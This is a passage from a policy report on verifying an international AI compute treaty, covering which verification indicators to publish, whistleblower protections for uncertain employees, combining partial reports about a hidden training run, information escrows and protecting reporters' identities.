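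A list may also narrow what people notice. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small growths. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last scan, and 20 of the radiologists missed it. Searching a scan takes far more concentration than remembering one or two signs of a breach while at work, so a list probably has a much weaker effect. But this risk is another reason to keep each list short, and to test whether its readers overlook breaches it doesn't mention.

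### Publishing part of the guide

Baker and colleagues describe the same dilemma in technical verification. Openness lets outsiders test a mechanism and both sides trust it, but also helps an inspected party find ways to fool it. They suggest making some details public and keeping others confidential, so that violators have to worry about both known and unknown mechanisms. Harack and colleagues would make the infrastructure transparent and keep at least some of the test content secret, because developers can otherwise "teach to the test".

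The advice to keep tests secret fits software better than it fits witnesses. A verifier can run a secret test on a company's model without anyone at the company knowing what it contains, but an employee can't notice a sign that nobody has told her about. Secrecy therefore suits the indicators that analysts and interviewers use, while the ones staff use have to be public or at least widely known.

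| Material | Publish? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, limits and counting methods | Yes | Violators know them already, and many staff don't |
| Signs that only staff can see | Mostly, sorted by job | The verifier can't use them without staff |
| Signs that analysts can find alone | No | Violators would hide them, and staff reports would not make up the loss |
| What triggers an inspection | No | A violator could stay just below the trigger |
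| Interview topics | Yes | Companies need to know that their secrets are safe |
| Exact interview questions | No | Managers could coach staff |
| Details for testing reports | No | Anyone inventing a report would include them |

The first row is the easiest to defend. A worked example of a thousand chips that train in FP8 for two weeks would show an engineer how to count and give a violator nothing new. The Research Controls division in the draft by Scher and colleagues could also publish its answers to researchers' questions, with the company's details removed, without revealing what makes inspectors suspicious.

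The research ban limits what a guide can contain. Article VIII forbids states from sharing prohibited research, including by teaching or publishing it, so a guide that explained a banned training method well enough for colleagues to recognize it might break the treaty. The guide would have to describe outward signs instead, such as a team whose models are much better than any it could have trained with its declared computing power.

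Some signs would help only a few specialists but would be valuable to a violator, so the verifier could give them privately to people in the relevant job. With 30 recipients and the same one-in-a-thousand chance that each passes the guide on, it would have a 97% chance of staying secret. However, a state that knew who the 30 were could pressure them, and if the chance rose to 2% each, the guide would have only about a 55% chance of staying secret. Holding a confidential document from foreign inspectors could also put a recipient in danger. This method is best suited to countries where the law clearly protects recipients.

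Interviewers can change their questions. Suppose the verifier has 60 questions, a company has learned 40 of them from earlier interviews, and each new interview uses five chosen at random. The chance that the company has prepared an employee for all five is about 12%. Across several interviews, the company would almost certainly face a question it hadn't rehearsed, and its employees would have to improvise answers that agree.

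The order of events also matters. Harack and colleagues describe arrangements in which one side commits to its material, for example by handing over a cryptographic hash, before it learns what the tests will be. A company could commit to its March records this way, and the verifier would choose its questions in April. The company could no longer adjust the records to fit the questions, though it could have falsified them from the start. Harack and colleagues add that a test can't surprise anyone once its content is known, so the verifier would need a steady supply of new ones.

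An inspected state may reasonably distrust secret criteria written by a rival. Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian warn that demands for openness already look one-sided to less powerful countries, and a hidden list of suspicious signs could look worse. Harack and colleagues, discussing secret tests of AI models, suggest that neutral states might get more access to the private material than either side would allow the other. Reviewers from such states could read the unpublished indicators and confirm that the verifier applies them equally to all states.

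The verifier could also publish indicators and questions once it has stopped using them, as exam boards publish old papers. Staff would see what kinds of discrepancy had mattered, and outside experts could point out indicators that had mostly flagged lawful work. Violators would learn from the published material too, so the verifier should retire an indicator only when it has a replacement.

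## Taking reports from people who are unsure, and combining them

Even with a good guide, many employees will have one odd fact and no opinion about what it means. Suppose a cluster operator notices that a job has kept its chips at full load for two weeks, although most jobs in her hall slow down at night. She has never seen the company's declaration, and she accuses nobody. The verifier would still like to hear from her, because it can check the declaration. Whether she speaks up may depend on whether the law protects her and whether she can ask somebody first. The verifier also has to be able to use a fact that proves nothing by itself.

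### What the law expects a reporter to believe

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who think they have found wrongdoing. Many US laws require a "reasonable belief", which *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) defines as what a reasonable person with similar expertise would believe in the same circumstances. This protects honest mistakes, since a court would compare a driver with other drivers and wouldn't expect her to know the chip register. But the reporter must also hold the belief. In *Nielsen v. AECOM* (2014), a federal appeals court read the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower section as requiring a belief that is both sincere and reasonable. The operator may not meet this requirement, because he believes only that the job is odd.

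California's law matters most in practice because most companies that develop frontier models are based there. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code as the most important existing protection for these companies' employees. The section protects employees who report information to the government or within the company, if they have reasonable cause to believe that it discloses a violation of law. A treaty breach would qualify only if it also broke a domestic law, so the legislation implementing the treaty would matter as much as the treaty.

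California's SB 53 also protects warnings about dangers that break no law, but only if the danger is catastrophic. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. As enacted, the law's whistleblower section covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes cluster operators.

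At the federal level, six senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee. In June 2026, two of them proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a House discussion draft from the same month, also has a section on AI whistleblowers. In late August, Sayidali and colleagues still described all three as proposals.

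Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that the bill, which is before the U.S. Congress, would not require reporters to prove that anyone broke the law, only to act in good faith. It would protect two kinds of disclosure. One is information "regarding an AI security vulnerability or AI violation", with no mention of what the reporter believes. The other is information about conduct that the reporter "reasonably believes" to be one of these. If the operator's job is an illegal run, the first kind may cover her. If the job is lawful, neither kind does, because there was no violation and she never believed there was one.

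The draft by Scher and colleagues leaves a similar gap. Article X covers credible information about violations, given in good faith, and doesn't require the reporter to allege or even suspect a breach. But information about a lawful job doesn't obviously concern a violation, so her protection could depend on whether the job was part of a breach, which she doesn't know. The EU's Whistleblower Directive is better here because it expressly covers reasonable suspicions about potential breaches, though she would still have to suspect something.

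| Rule | What the reporter must believe | Does it protect the operator if the job is a breach? | And if the job is lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement, Article X | Nothing specific, but she must act in good faith | Yes, if her information is credible | Unclear |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | That the information discloses a violation of law | Probably not | Probably not |
| California's SB 53 | That there is a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53's own rules | No, because of her job | No |
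| Proposed federal act | Nothing if there is a real violation, otherwise that there is one | Possibly, if it also breaks federal law | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | That the information is true and within the directive's scope | Only if she suspects a breach | Only if she reasonably suspects one |

A US railroad law comes closer to what she needs. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, cite it as protecting workers who report "in good faith, a hazardous safety or security condition". A worker can report a cracked rail without saying that anyone broke a rule. Treaty negotiators could go further and protect anyone who in good faith gives the verifier a fact about chips, training or declarations, whatever it turns out to show. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let companies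 take rivals' secrets by hiring their staff. The treaty clause should therefore list the kinds of fact it covers and apply only to reports made to the verifier's own office.

Trade secrets need a separate fix. Under US law, an employee who discloses one is immune from liability if she does so in confidence, to a lawyer or a federal, state or local official, and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity would not cover an engineer who told the Coalition Technical Body which number format her company uses, because she would not be speaking to a lawyer or to one of these officials.

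The federal bill also has gaps that matter when several people each know part of what happened. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that the bill doesn't expressly protect someone who helps another person make a disclosure. If a colleague told the operator the number format so that she could complete her report, the colleague might have no protection. The bill also leaves out employees of outside evaluators, who may see inside several companies. And a reporter who wanted protection for warning about a danger would have to show that the company failed to "appropriately respond" to it, which someone who has seen only one fact could hardly know.

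### Where to ask first

An unsure employee may want advice before she reports anything. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that Koch founded, offers this through a service called Third Opinion. The employee and the Initiative choose independent experts together, and she asks them questions anonymously through a secure platform. She doesn't have to reveal confidential information.

Such a service can explain the treaty's rules but cannot check what a company has declared. An outside expert could tell a training engineer that FP8 operations count in full, or that a three-day job on an old model may exceed the post-training ceiling, but not whether her company reported the run. An advice desk inside the verifier could look that up, but some employees would feel that calling the verifier already amounts to making a report.

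Asking outsiders can also be risky. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI accused of mishandling sensitive information dispute the charge. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch and two co-authors (2026), reports that one of the researchers says he was told OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but an employee who reads about the case may decide not to ask anyone about something odd in her work.

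Official channels exist too, such as the tool the EU's AI Office opened in November 2025 for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act by developers of general-purpose models. People can report anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can send them follow-up questions through the tool. These questions are especially useful when the reporter is unsure, because her first message will probably leave out something she didn't know was important.

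Reports also need a quick response. According to Ganz and Koch, the main deterrent to whistleblowing is the expectation that nothing will come of it. They cite the EU directive's deadlines of seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give substantive feedback. A treaty would need shorter deadlines, because a thousand H100s can cross the draft's threshold for banned training runs in under two weeks. Ganz and Koch also want agencies to have technical experts available, since an official who has never heard of FP8 may overlook an important report. Employees must also know the channel exists. Ganz and Koch would require notices in the workplace or annual written notices, and a company could check whether these work by asking a hundred employees where they would report a job that seemed odd.

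Aviation has a reporting channel for people who aren't accusing anyone. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance. A United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake six weeks earlier, but only United's pilots had received a warning. Two years later, the US aviation regulator set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System and had NASA run it, so that pilots wouldn't have to confide in the agency that could take away their licenses. NASA's analysts may call the reporter with questions before removing the name from the report. The regulator also generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. A treaty could offer the same protections to a technician who threw away four dead H100s and later learned that this was a breach.

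### Five people and one run

After collecting single facts, the verifier still has to connect them. In July 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix sent headquarters a memo warning that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. In August, staff at a Minnesota flight school were unsure about a student, Zacarias Moussaoui, who had little experience and wanted to learn to fly a large jet, and they rightly reported him. *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004) found that the headquarters managers named on the Phoenix memo didn't see it until after the attacks. The commission doubted that acting on the memo would have uncovered the plot, but thought it might have led the FBI to take Moussaoui more seriously.

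The cluster of a thousand H100s from the earlier example is again training a model for 14 days, but this time the company has told the verifier that the chips are answering customers' queries. Five people each send the verifier one fact.

| Report | What it supports alone |
|---|---|
| A technician says that the job used 1,000 H100s | Very little, since many lawful jobs are this large |
| The operator says that it ran for 14 days at full load | That the job may not be ordinary customer inference |
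| A training engineer says that her team trained in FP8 | That some training took place |
| A performance engineer says that utilization was 50% | Almost nothing, since this is a normal figure |
| A compliance clerk says that the company declared customer inference | Nothing, since most such declarations are true |

None of these reports alone would justify sending inspectors. Together, the first two let the verifier estimate that the total was between 3.6 × 10²³ and 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, if the job was training and utilization was between 30% and 60%. That is far above the reporting limit and possibly above the ban threshold. Adding the number format raises the lower end to 7.2 × 10²³. Adding the utilization as well gives a total of 1.2 × 10²⁴, which could be lawful only under a carve-out.

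The clerk's report adds nothing to the arithmetic, but it may be the most useful of the five when combined with the training engineer's. The company declared that the chips were doing inference, but the engineer says her team was training on them. The two reports contradict each other whatever the size of the run, and the verifier could act on them without the other three. Because the verifier already holds the company's declarations, though, it can most easily do without reports that merely repeat them, including the clerk's.

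All of this assumes the five reports are about the same job. The technician may identify it by the hall, the operator by a job number and the engineer by a project's code name. Suppose the verifier links each of the other four reports to the technician's with 90% confidence, independently. The chance that all five are about the same job is then 0.9⁴, or about 66%. In the remaining third of cases, the verifier would be calculating the size of a single run from reports about different jobs. A reporting form should therefore ask everyone for the site, the start date and any job number, even if these details seem irrelevant.

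The verifier should also ask how each person knows. If the operator and the technician heard about the job from the same colleague, their reports count as one. A form with separate boxes for what the reporter saw and what they were told would catch most such cases. It could also have a box for innocent explanations the reporter has already checked, so the verifier doesn't have to check them again.

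Finally, someone has to bring the reports together and compare them. The draft lets people report either to the technical body or through domestic channels in each state, which have to be interoperable with it. The operator might therefore report to her own government and the engineer to the technical body. The draft makes the technical body's Information Consolidation division responsible for combining information.

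### Holding a report until another arrives

Some employees would speak only if they knew they weren't the only ones. In *Information Escrows* (2012), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic propose letting people deposit a report with a trusted intermediary, who passes it on only when a condition is met, such as a second report about the same person. Their main example is sexual harassment, where the first person to accuse a powerful colleague takes the greatest risk. The US non-profit Callisto later built such a matching system for college students.

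Two victims of the same harasser can both name him, but the technician and the performance engineer saw different things and have no wrongdoer to name. Neither fact looks like an allegation, so the intermediary would have to match their reports by site and date. It would also need enough technical knowledge to see that "FP8" and "14 days" are related.

An escrow that releases reports only in pairs can also keep the verifier from hearing about a breach. Suppose each of the five people has a 20% chance of reporting, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports is 67%, but the chance that at least two do is only 26%. For the verifier to hear as often as it would without the escrow, the escrow would have to raise each person's chance to about 40%. That may be realistic for frightened employees, because the escrow would reassure them. An employee who merely doesn't know what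 her fact means needs someone to look up the declaration more than she needs a second reporter.

If no second report comes, a deposit could sit unread while the company finishes its training run and starts another. The intermediary should therefore ask each person at the start whether to release the report anyway, keep it longer or delete it if there is no match after, say, 30 days. An employee who chooses release has a month to change her mind. Deleting a report protects the person who made it but prevents it from being matched with a later one, so the intermediary could offer to keep only the site and the date.

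For an AI treaty, it would usually be better for the escrow to pass on the fact at once and hold back only the name. A harassment investigator may have nothing but testimony, whereas the verifier can look for a second piece of evidence in declarations, logs and power readings. If the operator's fact arrives alone, the verifier can ask about that job in its next interviews. The escrow would then release her name only if she agrees, for example because the verifier needs her as a witness. If the fact itself identifies her, the escrow has to hold back the fact too.

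Employees also have to trust whoever runs the escrow. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2020) describes a cryptographic escrow that several parties with different interests run jointly. No minority of them can read a report or identify its author before enough matching reports arrive. If the United States, China and three neutral states ran one together, the two rivals couldn't open a report without help from at least one neutral state. The paper includes a working prototype, but it matches accusations against the same culprit, which is simpler than recognizing that a report of a number format and a report of a duration describe the same run.

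### A hundred and fifty false alarms and twenty inspections

Encouraging unsure people to report will produce more false alarms. If 3% of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at AI companies come across a misleading sign each year, and all of them report it, the verifier will receive 150 false alarms a year. Article X allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each party's territory.

Even those 20 may be hard to get. Each needs credible information and the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modeled the procedure, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that convention's Executive Council vote against it. Yet no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years. A verifier that relied on challenge inspections to tell good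 reports from bad ones might therefore never get to check any.

Most of the 150 reports would concern declared sites, where the draft already provides for continuous verification, so an inspector who works in the building can look at the job the same afternoon. Challenge inspections are mainly for places where no inspector should need to be, such as a warehouse that an electrician thinks is full of servers. They are also better for finding servers than records, because the state has 24 hours to grant access. A company could delete a log in minutes, but it could hardly remove a thousand servers during that time, when officials may inspect people and vehicles that leave.

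The verifier can therefore start with checks that take less effort. Suppose comparing the reports with the declarations and the list of carve-outs explains 70% of the 150 false alarms, which leaves 45. Asking the reporter a follow-up question explains half of those, and checking the site's logs and power readings explains 80% of the rest. That leaves four or five, well within the limit. If each report takes two working days on average, fewer than two analysts could handle a year's reports. These rates are invented, but a verifier could measure real ones in its first year.

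Each stage will also wrongly clear some real breaches. If each one clears 10% of those that reach it, only 73% remain after all three. The verifier should therefore keep every report on file and reopen it when a related one arrives. In the five-person case, the first stage might well have cleared the technician's report, since a thousand busy chips are consistent with the declaration, but the report becomes useful again when the training engineer writes in.

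Baker and colleagues suggest five increasingly severe responses for cases that stay ambiguous:

1. asking the inspected party for clarification;
2. focusing the investigation on particular sites, activities or employees, for instance by sampling more of their work;
3. using more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows, such as letting more people read the declared code;
4. demanding in extreme cases that some or all of the party's clusters be switched off during the investigation;
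5. imposing part of a penalty, or a penalty with some probability, so that a state can't carry out a large violation as a series of ambiguous small ones.

Asking the other side for clarification works better than one might expect. In 1973, US officials saw that the Soviet Union was building what looked like new missile silos, which would have breached an agreement from the previous year. They raised it in the Standing Consultative Commission, a body the two countries had set up for such questions. The Soviet side said the silos were launch control centers, and the United States agreed after receiving further intelligence. An inspection could hardly have settled the matter with less effort, but the explanation was convincing only because the United States could check it by other means.

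Article XI of the draft gives the questioned state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Five days is still long enough to alter records. If the verifier asks why a job ran at full load at night, the company could fabricate matching customer queries by the end of the week. The verifier should secure copies of the relevant logs, or at least their hashes, before it asks, even though asking first would be easier.

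The second response is more burdensome for both sides. Baker and colleagues compare it to how the International Atomic Energy Agency takes a complete new inventory of a nuclear facility after some ambiguous findings. They consider the burden partly useful, because it gives the inspected party a reason to keep accurate records. A company whose engineers constantly left old labels on new jobs would soon learn to correct them.

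Baker and colleagues would pay rewards only for allegations that the verifier can confirm independently, since rewards could otherwise attract invented ones. This rule works for a whistleblower who describes a whole breach, but the performance engineer who wrote only "50%" made no allegation to confirm, though her figure may have completed the case. The verifier could divide a reward among everyone whose facts it used. It would have to pay discreetly, because a sudden payment could also show an employer who talked.

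### When only a few people knew

Checking a report can expose the person who made it. In 2017, the news site *The Intercept* received a secret US intelligence document on Russian hacking and showed the government a copy to find out whether it was genuine. Creases in the copy suggested that someone had printed the document. According to the FBI's affidavit, six people had printed it, and only one of them, the contractor Reality Winner, had been in email contact with the site. The journalists didn't know her name, but their check helped the government identify her, and she went to prison.

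An AI company could reason in the same way. Suppose 12 people knew a run's utilization and eight knew what the company had declared, but only one knew both. If the verifier asks a question that mentions both facts, the company can identify her as the source. The verifier should therefore ask about as little as possible, and preferably about something that many employees could have seen. "Please send the logs for all jobs in March" is safer than "Why was utilization 50% on a job that you declared as inference?"

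Random checks also help hide the fact that someone has reported. Suppose a company with a hidden run thinks there is a 5% chance that somebody has reported it. If the verifier asks for a job's records only after a tip, a request for the hidden run's records tells the company that somebody talked. If the verifier also asks for the records of a randomly chosen 10% of jobs, the same request raises the company's estimate only to about 34%. If it checks half of all jobs, the figure is about 10%. A verifier that relies on insiders therefore has a reason to run random checks beyond the usual one, which is to catch errors.

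The draft makes identities harder to protect than it needs to. One paragraph of Article X lets the technical body disclose a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary, and another requires it to pass everything it receives to the United States and China without filtering. If the two conflict, a Chinese or American engineer who reports a company in her own country can't be sure that her government won't receive her name. Negotiators should state that the first paragraph overrides the second. The draft also provides for anonymous channels, which would help, but removing her name from the report isn't enough if only four people knew what it contains. The body would also need permission to delay passing on such details or to make them less specific.

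Combining reports can also put suspicion on the wrong person. If the verifier confronts the company with the chip count, the duration, the format, the utilization and the false declaration, the company may look for someone who knew all five, probably a manager who reported nothing. The draft protects whistleblowers, as well as family members and close associates who help them or are at risk because of the disclosure. Ganz and Koch would also protect people whose employer mistakenly believes they are whistleblowers. That rule is especially important for a treaty that relies on scattered facts.
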